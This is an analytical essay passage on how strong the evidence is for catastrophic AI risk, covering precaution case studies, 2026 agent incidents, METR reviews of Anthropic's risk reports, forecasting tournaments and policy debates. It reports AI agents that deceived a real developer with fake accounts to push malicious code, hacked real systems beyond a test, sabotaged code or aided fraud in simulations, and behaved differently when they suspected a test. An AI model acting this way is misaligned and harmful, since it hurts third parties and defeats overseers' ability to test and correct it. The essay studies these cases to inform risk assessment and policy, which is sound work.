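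The European Environment Agency's two *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* reports suggest that false alarms are much rarer than real dangers that governments are slow to act on. Every case study in the first volume (2001) covered a danger of this kind. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution but received none they considered suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation. They judged 28 to be real risks, including ozone loss and global warming, and 32 to be undecided. In another 11, no regulator had acted. In 13, they found that critics had looked at only part of the risk or that the precautions had created new risks. Only four were false alarms by their definition: swine flu, saccharin, irradiated food and a maize disease.

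Four out of 88 is a misleadingly low rate of false alarms, because the definition is so strict. A case counted as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted and later evidence gave high confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. Such evidence is rare. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in people. The supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism was mistaken but does not count, because no government restricted the vaccine. If all 11 unregulated cases were false alarms, the risk would be real in 28 of the 43 cases with a clear answer, or 65%, which is close to Mazur's figure. That is only a rough check, since some of the 11 involved real hazards.

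Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently. They conclude that fear of false alarms should not prevent justified precautions. Their evidence partly supports this, since critics had chosen the 88 cases as examples of overreaction and about a third turned out to be real risks. The agency's second volume warns that people often misread a study that finds no statistically significant harm as proof of safety (European Environment Agency). But neither collection gives the odds that a warning of global catastrophe is correct. Nearly all the cases were about ordinary products and pollutants, and no collection could include a warning of human extinction that came true, because no one would be left to record it.

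## Which features of these disputes does AI risk share, and which does it lack?

Some researchers now give this kind of warning about AI. They think that systems much more capable than today's could cause a global catastrophe, either because people misuse them, for example to make a biological weapon, or because the systems pursue aims their makers did not intend, a problem called *misalignment*. Sceptics doubt that AI could do harm on that scale, or too fast for anyone to correct the mistake, though few deny that it can do harm.

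### Incidents without a catastrophe

There have been no AI catastrophes to count, but 2026 brought several smaller incidents with *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The institute had allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. In 9 of 43 runs it went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used false identities to pressure a real developer into approving harmful code.

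Claude models also broke into real systems during four other tests. Their instructions said that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left them connected (Anthropic (2026), *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*). An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, testified about that case at a US Senate hearing (Painter (2026), *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

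These may be ordinary engineering faults, and an agent that goes too far in doing its job is very different from one with plans of its own. The testers had asked for hacking and switched off the safeguards, and in four cases the model had wrong information about what was real. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that such incidents were "a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", though it later retreated from the letter, according to a critic's list in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. In an online discussion called *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, one participant argues that today's models generally admit their mistakes when asked and do not try to influence the world beyond their task, though another participant disputes part of this.

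Some people see an early signal in what the models did when they met an obstacle. Those who argue that AI poses a catastrophic risk have long predicted that a capable system would deceive people and take access without permission, because both are useful steps towards almost any goal. Confusion about what was real can't fully explain the model's behaviour. When AISI replayed its scenario and told the model that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, the attack rate did not fall, even though the same model, asked separately, often said that attacking would be harmful (AISI, October 2026, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*).

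The incidents are good evidence that agents will sometimes deceive people and break into systems to finish a task, which is one step in the argument. The worst scenarios also require models to have lasting aims of their own and hide them, and the incidents are not evidence of that. Wildfire smoke was similarly partial evidence in the nuclear winter dispute.

Even the incidents are hard to count. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, missed a batch, and found the fourth while preparing records for METR. It then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and no other incident as serious turned up. The first search found about 1 incident in 47,000 transcripts, whereas AISI's rate was about 1 in 5. Neither figure is the rate in everyday use, which outsiders cannot work out because the companies hold the records.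 Doll and Hill, by contrast, could look up deaths in public registers. Using Claude to search for Claude's misbehaviour is also open to the obvious objection that the searcher may miss the same things as the model it is checking.

The record is even less informative about misuse. Over about eleven months, Anthropic did not run its bioweapon filters on 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Even if none of those chats led to harm, we would learn little about the danger, because people paid to work with a model are not the people most likely to want a weapon.

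### Analogies in place of cosmic rays

Nothing in nature does for AI what cosmic rays did for colliders, so people rely on looser comparisons.

One comparison is between humans and other apes. Gorillas are stronger than humans, but their survival now depends on human decisions, which suggests that greater intelligence brings control. However, gorillas did not design humans, test them or choose which ones to keep. Evolution is a closer comparison. Natural selection favoured whatever led to more surviving offspring, yet it produced people who use contraception. So a process that selects for one thing can produce a mind that wants another. But evolution had no engineers to inspect the results and change the process.

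Sceptics sometimes compare advanced AI to large companies, which can do things no individual can and often pursue profit at other people's expense. Governments have kept these companies under control, if imperfectly. But unlike advanced AI, companies consist of people, who need sleep, can go to prison, and may report their employer to the police.

The dispute is about whether AI systems that people train will keep aims that people accept as the systems become more capable. Comparisons with apes and companies provide little evidence about this. Evolution is relevant, but it is a single case with a very different training process, so it makes misalignment plausible without showing how likely it is.

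### Tests that a model may recognise

AI researchers can set up a harmless version of the feared situation and watch what happens, which physicists worried about black holes could not do. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues tested leading models as agents in simulated high-stakes jobs. Some of the models secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, or mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. The polyoma experiments followed the same reasoning.

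A mouse virus, though, could not act differently because it was in a laboratory. In AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. To see why this matters, suppose that a model misbehaves 20% of the time when it takes a situation to be real, but only 1% of the time when it suspects a test. If it suspects 96% of tests, the testers will observe misbehaviour in

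0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 20% ≈ 1.8%

of them. In real use, where it had no such suspicion, the rate would be about eleven times higher.

The 1% and 20% figures are invented, and a model can suspect a test without behaving differently. Whether suspicion changes behaviour is now disputed. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 and said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognising the tests.

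In principle this dispute could be settled as the one over the ozone hole was, because the two explanations predict different results. If training explains the improvement, the newer models should also attack less in runs where they don't suspect a test. But such runs are becoming rare, and they are hard to identify because a model may not write down its suspicions. Researchers can also try to suppress the internal activity that goes with suspicion. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misbehaviour rose in some tests. However, it is hard to confirm that researchers have found the right activity to suppress.

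Testing also carries some of the risk it is meant to measure, as it did for the biologists at Asilomar. After its July incident, AISI paused its most dangerous hacking tests. It tightened internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered how it designs tests, then resumed most of the paused tests around the end of September (AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)).

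### Calculating the odds of losing control

Konopinski's group could calculate whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere because physicists had equations for how hot gas gains and loses energy. In 2025 Max Tegmark and three of his students proposed a similar calculation for AI. Tegmark had earlier questioned the use of Earth's survival as evidence that colliders are safe. The group wants companies to estimate the "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control, according to the Guardian article *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*. The name refers to the odds Arthur Compton gave that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Those odds are a weak precedent because Compton seems to have made them up.

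Tegmark's own estimate for a highly advanced AI is 90%, according to PC Gamer. His group treated supervision as a contest between a trusted AI and a stronger one, each with a skill rating like a chess player's. Under the usual chess formula, a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(400/400)) = 1/11, or about 9%.

The group used four games, including a debate and a hunt for sabotaged code, to study how ratings relate to the success of supervision. It then considered chains of supervisors, each watching a slightly stronger system. With a total rating gap of 400 points, the best chain succeeded about 52% of the time in the debate game and 9 to 14% in the other three.

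The weakness of this calculation is in its inputs and assumptions, not its arithmetic. The physicists had measured how fast nuclei react, whereas no one has measured the gap between a future AI and its supervisors, or shown that winning a parlour game is much like controlling a real system. The calculation also assumes that the stronger AI is working against its supervisor. Suppose that supervision fails 90% of the time when the AI does this, and never fails otherwise. The chance of losing control is then 90% if every such AI works against its supervisor, but only 0.9% if one in a hundred does. We have no theory for deciding which is closer to the truth, so the answer depends mostly on model uncertainty.

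The request is more reasonable than the number. Tegmark wants several companies to agree on a method, which would at least make them state their assumptions where others could challenge them. They have no method to agree on at present, and Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled ways to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

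### Models that change faster than the reviews

AI models change faster than CFCs or cigarettes did. CFC-11 had the same properties in 1987 as in 1974. Cigarettes changed a little, with filters and milder tobacco, but slowly enough for researchers to follow smokers for fifty years. AI companies replace their models within months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August and covered its models as of 15 July. METR published a review of the part on misalignment 97 days after that cutoff, and by then Anthropic had released newer models.

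Tests also become less useful as models reach the top scores. In February 2026, Anthropic reported on whether AI could dangerously speed up research by automating it. Its models had reached the top of most of the tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's reviewers said in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. They had been more satisfied with the case on sabotage. METR (2025) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, partly because of their limited abilities. METR (2026) reached a similar view of Opus 4.6, but would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

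| Anthropic's report | Danger | Anthropic's rating | METR's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Sabotage by the model | Very low but not negligible | Agreed |
| February 2026 | Sabotage by the model | Very low but not negligible | Agreed, but thought that test recognition might weaken the evidence |
| February 2026 | Automated research | Very low | The report did not adequately support this |
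| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low | Agreed as a best guess |
| August 2026 | Automated research | Low | Agreed, but thought the models might have crossed an early-warning threshold |

The ratings rose within a year, but the models, the tests and sometimes the definition of the danger changed too. No one can therefore read the ratings as repeated measurements of the same thing, as chemists could with measurements of ozone.

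### What METR could conclude

The October review of the misalignment section is the best worked example of what present evidence can support. Anthropic had considered eight ways a misaligned model might lead to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, planting flaws in code to help later models, or copying itself to computers outside the company. The argument that the risk was low had eight main claims. The first was that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately get around the company's oversight.

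Several of the other claims depend on that one. Anthropic had seen no severe misalignment, but this is reassuring only if the company would have noticed it. Its own list of limitations includes the possibility that models hide things better and recognise tests more often than it believes. The claims are therefore not independent, because the same error could affect several of them.

METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because its reviewers thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because training or safeguards had made them safe (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public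 version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Current models pose little risk because their capabilities are limited, and those limits will not last. Suppose that the chance of a model being seriously misaligned is between 1% and 50%, and that a misaligned model today has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is then between 1 in a million and 1 in 20,000, which is low even though no one knows much about misalignment. If a later model had a 1 in 2 chance of causing a catastrophe, the same uncertainty about misalignment would put the risk between 0.5% and 25%. The evidence is therefore enough to judge the models of July 2026, but not to judge successors that are much more capable.

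Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as fairly lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR had far more access for its later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but it could publish less. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), raised the early-warning threshold.

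Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it keeps information secret because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. That is a fair reason, and the Surgeon General's committee never faced this problem because it reviewed published articles. But secrecy makes agreement harder to reach. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argues that outside scientists should be able to read the evidence and form their own view. If they see only the evaluators' verdict, they cannot tell whether the investigation was careful or too friendly to the company.

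### Will there be time to correct mistakes?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and the spread of those products through the economy. They argue that the spread is slow because people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first power station, since their owners had to rearrange whole buildings to benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that no sensible organisation will trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable with minor ones. If so, a badly misaligned system should fail early, when failure does little harm.

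Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of catastrophe from AI, expects no usable warning. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) takes its definition of a fire alarm from his 2017 essay. A fire alarm in this sense is an event that makes it common knowledge that people should act and that acting is socially acceptable. Smoke alone may not do this. In a 1968 experiment, psychologists let smoke into a room where people were filling in forms. 75% of people who were alone reported it, but only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it did. Yudkowsky thinks AI will produce many signs of danger but no event that works as a fire alarm. He adds that even inventors misjudge how close they are, as Wilbur Wright did in 1901 when he put human flight fifty years away. In the most worrying version of the argument, a misaligned AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop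 pretending, so its behavior gives no warning before the disaster.

The 2026 incidents count against the strongest form of this view. Agents misbehaved while they were still too weak to do great harm, people noticed, and AISI changed its tests. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. This is roughly the correction process Narayanan and Kapoor describe. But the incidents also cast doubt on their claim that organisations will withhold power from unproven systems, because a configuration error gave the agents access to the real internet.

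Slow adoption by the rest of the economy may also matter less than it did for electricity. AI companies can use a new model on the day they finish it, and they use it to build the next one. Anthropic estimates, based on ratings by its models, that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, compared with under 1% in February. Cotra considers it very uncertain whether this work will produce a sudden jump in ability, but if it does, the jump will happen before any product has to spread. The two views seem to differ mainly on whether such a jump will occur, and a record of past incidents cannot resolve that question.

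A warning does not guarantee a sensible response. AI Impacts lists the ozone hole as a warning sign that was closely relevant to the danger and contributed to a treaty. But mad cow disease, which had little to do with genetic engineering, preceded a sharp rise in European opposition to genetically modified crops. The suspicion that COVID-19 came from a laboratory led to some attempts to ban risky virus research but no significant change in policy.

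### Asilomar as a model

People who want AI researchers to act before any disaster often cite the biologists at Asilomar. In a 2015 study of the conference, Katja Grace looked for lessons about AI. The two cases are partly alike. In both, people who knew the technology well raised the alarm without any victims to point to, and had to decide how to work safely before they knew how large the danger was. In 2017 AI researchers met at the same conference centre and drew up 23 principles, though these included nothing like the biologists' levels of containment.

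In *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, the historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser argue that the usual story gives the scientists too much credit, and that Asilomar was a small part of a much longer negotiation. Citizens in Cambridge, Ann Arbor, Princeton, San Diego and several other places worked out their own rules. Cambridge demanded a biohazards committee and regular inspections, which the federal rules did not, and later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude that public involvement built the trust the industry needed. Public involvement clearly didn't drive the industry away, but Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would probably have attracted it anyway.

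The local rules worked partly because a city could protect its residents by inspecting its own laboratories, whereas people anywhere can use an AI model trained in one city. No single funder has as much influence over AI companies as NIH had over biologists. The biologists were also able to leave weapons off the agenda, as Grace describes, but misuse is a large part of what people fear from AI.

One part of Asilomar does carry over to AI, the rule that containment should start strict and change as knowledge improves. AISI did something like this when it paused its tests and then resumed them with tighter controls. But after NIH relaxed its rules for K-12, laboratories kept using the same strain that specialists had studied. If an AI company relaxed its controls because of one model's record, it would be applying the relaxed controls to a different model within months.

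Aidinoff and Kaiser's other example, the polygraph, may be closer to the present state of AI. Scientists doubted it and helped keep its results out of most courtrooms, but employers used it anyway. By 1983 Americans were taking more than a million polygraph tests a year outside the federal government. The scientists' doubts limited its use only in the courts, where judges were willing to act on them.

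## Have assessments and structured debate narrowed disagreement about AI risk?

People can use structured debate to work out exactly where they disagree, even when they lack the data to settle the question. Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, has brought together people with opposing views of AI risk, let them argue for weeks or months, and compared their estimates before and after. The participants learned a good deal about each other's reasons but hardly changed their minds.

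### Four months of argument

The first experiment, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. The other 89 were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurately predicting events up to about two years ahead. Participants could earn money by persuading others.

By the end, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A catastrophe was defined as the death of more than 10% of people within five years. The groups were furthest apart on AI. Experts put the chance that it would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

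Few participants had changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because no one could check a forecast for 2100 for a very long time. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

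The first of these observations has an innocent explanation. Someone who thinks the danger begins only when AI surpasses humans will make ordinary short-term forecasts and extreme long-term ones. The second is harder to excuse, but people who misjudge their colleagues can still be right about AI.

The tournament had other weaknesses. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long treated AI as a major danger. One commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may not have been typical. The discussion was mostly in writing, and one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the subject in the meantime.

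Estimates of small probabilities also depend on how the question is worded. When the institute asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as odds ("1 in …") instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. Wording probably affects experts and superforecasters less, but even a much smaller effect would matter for estimates as low as 0.38%.

### What would change their minds

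In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people and a better format, which included video calls. In this *adversarial collaboration*, opponents worked together to find out why they disagreed. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. The results appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

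| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100: at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same: at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI outperforms human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI causes extinction or other severe, widespread harm within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

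An "existential catastrophe" here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's estimate fell by a fifth, but perhaps not because of the arguments. Of the six members who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because AI had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

The sceptics and the concerned group could each summarise the other's arguments well, and both expected powerful AI this century, so neither misunderstanding nor disbelief in powerful AI explains their disagreement. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human would be hard even for a very capable system. They also distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group's starting point was that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

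The institute also asked for *cruxes*, questions expected to be answered by 2030 whose answers would change people's estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents' estimates from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points on average, or by about 5%.

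That seems very little, but no one can expect a finding to move their own estimate in a particular direction. Suppose that a concerned person puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring result. With that result their estimate would fall to 6.2%, and without it the estimate would rise to 29.7%. The average is

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%,

which is where they started. If the average came out lower, they should already have lowered their estimate. The gap therefore shrinks on average only if the two sides disagree about which result is likely.

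The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned group cared most about progress in preventing misalignment, while the sceptics cared about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. One set of flights could test the rival explanations of the ozone hole, but most findings that would change one side's view of AI risk would not change the other's. The break-ins of 2026 are closer to what the sceptics asked for than anything available in 2023, though an agent that can hack a website may not be able to copy itself and evade shutdown.

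For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. Following peers can be sensible, since a trusted colleague may have seen new evidence. But if everyone waits for their colleagues, a group can keep an opinion long after its members privately doubt it.

Such stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers in other fields who had worked with their opponents. About 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said no one's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

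At a Harvard event with a talk and a two-sided conversation, the audience's median estimate of existential risk from AI developed without restraint rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who already knew more about the subject changed their views less. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety research were the least worried. Learning the arguments may make people more worried, but worried people are also more likely to study the arguments or attend a talk about them.

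### Who has been more accurate so far?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall, and that both had clearly beaten educated members of the public. Superforecasters and experts had both expected too much progress in climate technology and too little in AI. The superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did, for example on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

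This removes the simplest reason to prefer the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, which was that they are better at forecasting. Their larger error on AI also slightly supports the concerned side, because faster progress leaves less time to prepare. But the sceptics of 2023 expected powerful AI too, and their low estimates rested mainly on what they thought would happen afterwards, which none of the 38 questions could test.

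### Why the surveys do not form a trend

The institute now runs a standing panel, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Its 339 experts make forecasts every month, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. In the ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI was, in each of two scenarios, to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

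In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), the median expert puts the risk at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid. So an expert's overall estimate depends heavily on how fast they expect AI to improve. Someone who thought these two scenarios were equally likely and the only possibilities would put the risk by 2100 at 6%.

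The panel agrees much more about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The panelists' written answers indicate that they disagree about whether such an event would grow into a global catastrophe or frighten governments into acting first. Yudkowsky and *AI as Normal Technology* have a similar disagreement over warning signs.

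A median doesn't measure how far apart people are. It is 10% if everyone on a panel says 10%, but also if two-fifths say 0.1%, a fifth say 10% and two-fifths say 50%. The institute's summary gives no quartiles for the catastrophe forecasts, so readers can't tell from its medians whether opinions have converged.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, see everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of AI risk, each rating only those they knew about. They mostly agreed on who was most exposed to the risks and who should deal with them. They disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were, especially for risks with no past cases to count, such as misalignment.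 According to the paper, the method "exposes rather than resolves" such disagreements.

Anyone who lines up the main results might think that opinion has swung wildly.

| Study | Who answered | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Experts; superforecasters | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3%; 0.38% |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | Concerned; sceptics | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | 20%; 0.12% |
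| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Experts on the particular risk | At least a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm from AI's dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (a mean) |
| Standing panel, 2026 | Experts | More than 10% of people die within five years because of AI | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow; 10% if rapid |

The figures measure different things. The third row counts a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, but the fourth counts only events that cause more than 800 million deaths. People were chosen for the 2023 groups because they disagreed, so the medians describe two camps rather than the profession. The third row gives a mean, which a few very high answers can raise well above the median. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

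Measuring a trend would require asking the same people the same question repeatedly. The standing panel first did this in its eighth round, with a question about AI's effect on society by 2040 (Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). Even there, the wording needs care. The institute had to correct its first report after a reader noticed that it had misdescribed one of its questions, according to a discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

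Even if estimates of AI risk converged, that would not settle the dispute. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models a survey question. The median answer was 10%, and 90% of the answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than human experts give. But the models probably learned from mostly the same text, including earlier surveys of experts, so their agreement is hardly better evidence than one model's answer.

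### Two international panels

Governments have also turned to assessment panels. After a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, they commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisers, and the published list includes China but not the United States. The writers have full control of the text but do not recommend policies, a rule that also applied to the Surgeon General's committee on smoking.

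The report describes an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The second edition adds that the evidence may stay poor because models have become better at telling tests from real use.

The series describes the disagreement over loss of control without resolving it. The first edition, in January 2025, reported that some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm would be so great. Reporting the range of views is more useful than a consensus limited to what the most cautious member would sign, which was the weakness of the panel that assessed the West Antarctic ice sheet. But it gives little help to a government that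 wants to know which of the three groups is right.

The United Nations has a separate panel of 40 scientists and other experts, who serve in a personal capacity. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans a full one for 2027 (UN (2026)). It warns that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act. According to UN News' *‘The science is here’*, the panel also found that researchers lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that nothing guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions.

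Sceptics could accept much of this. No one can guarantee that a new drug or aircraft will never do harm either, so the lack of a guarantee does not show how large the danger is. The finding about methods of control is more informative, because engineers do have well-tested ways to make aircraft safe.

The two panels are not independent, since Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel. He has warned publicly about catastrophic risk for years. The other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said at the launch that the risks to "our species" were already too high. The Surgeon General's committee would have excluded both for taking a public position. Excluding everyone who has spoken out would deprive an AI panel of much of its expertise, but sceptics have some reason to wonder whether the leaders are neutral. The *International AI Safety Report* partly addresses this concern by including sceptics.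 Arvind Narayanan is one of its senior advisers, and Sayash Kapoor helped write it.

Access to evidence is a bigger problem than the choice of members. Both panels review existing research, as the Surgeon General's committee did, but AI companies hold much of the best evidence about AI. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed drafts of the *International AI Safety Report*, but reviewing a draft does not require a company to open its records. Even METR, which has seen some of those records, cannot publish everything it finds.

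### How much evidence should policy wait for?

In 2024 California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. He said that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill had written to tell him there was little evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. The investor Martin Casado argued that governments should not write new rules until they understand AI's *marginal risk*, the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

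Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies also called for more research when they wanted to delay regulation. They print remarks by opponents of AI rules beside remarks from those earlier campaigns and invite readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to believe that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

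The resemblance should make people suspicious, but it does not refute the argument. The claim that there was no proof that cigarettes were harmful was defensible in January 1954 but not ten years later, because the evidence had grown stronger. The evidence on catastrophic AI risk is much weaker than the evidence on smoking was in 1964.

Casper and colleagues argue more convincingly that the evidence is weak partly because of who controls it. Companies choose what to disclose, and lawyers advise them not to put dangers in writing because a court might later see the documents. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986, but nine successes are only enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 28% per flight.

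They therefore distinguish between *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and *process* regulation, which governs how they do it. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but it is a reason to adopt process regulation, which produces evidence. They list 15 measures, including registering the largest models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15, and the United Kingdom and the United States had fully adopted one each.

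The strongest case against acting on speculative risks is that the risk estimates may be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimating a probability of AI catastrophe is not meaningful because no past data exist to calibrate it. The surveys partly support them, since the estimates of two well-informed groups still differed by a factor of more than 150 after eight weeks of discussion. A government that based a strict rule on either estimate would be choosing a group more than following the evidence. Strict rules also harm people when the alarm is false, as the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976 did.

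This objection is much weaker against reporting rules, which are useful whether the true risk is 0.12% or 20%. But Casper and colleagues are too quick to call the costs of process regulation negligible. Filling in a registration form costs little, but independently assessing every large model is expensive, and would be hardest to fund for companies smaller than those that have already promised such assessments.

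Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, including Narayanan, argued in 2024 that highly committal policy should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues criticised their proposals as vague and pointed out that five of the 17 had not disclosed ties to technology companies. In 2025 Bommasani and a slightly larger group published a more specific version that listed their industry ties. They accepted that tobacco and oil companies had misused uncertainty, and proposed that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about safety, track harms after release, and protect outside researchers from legal threats.

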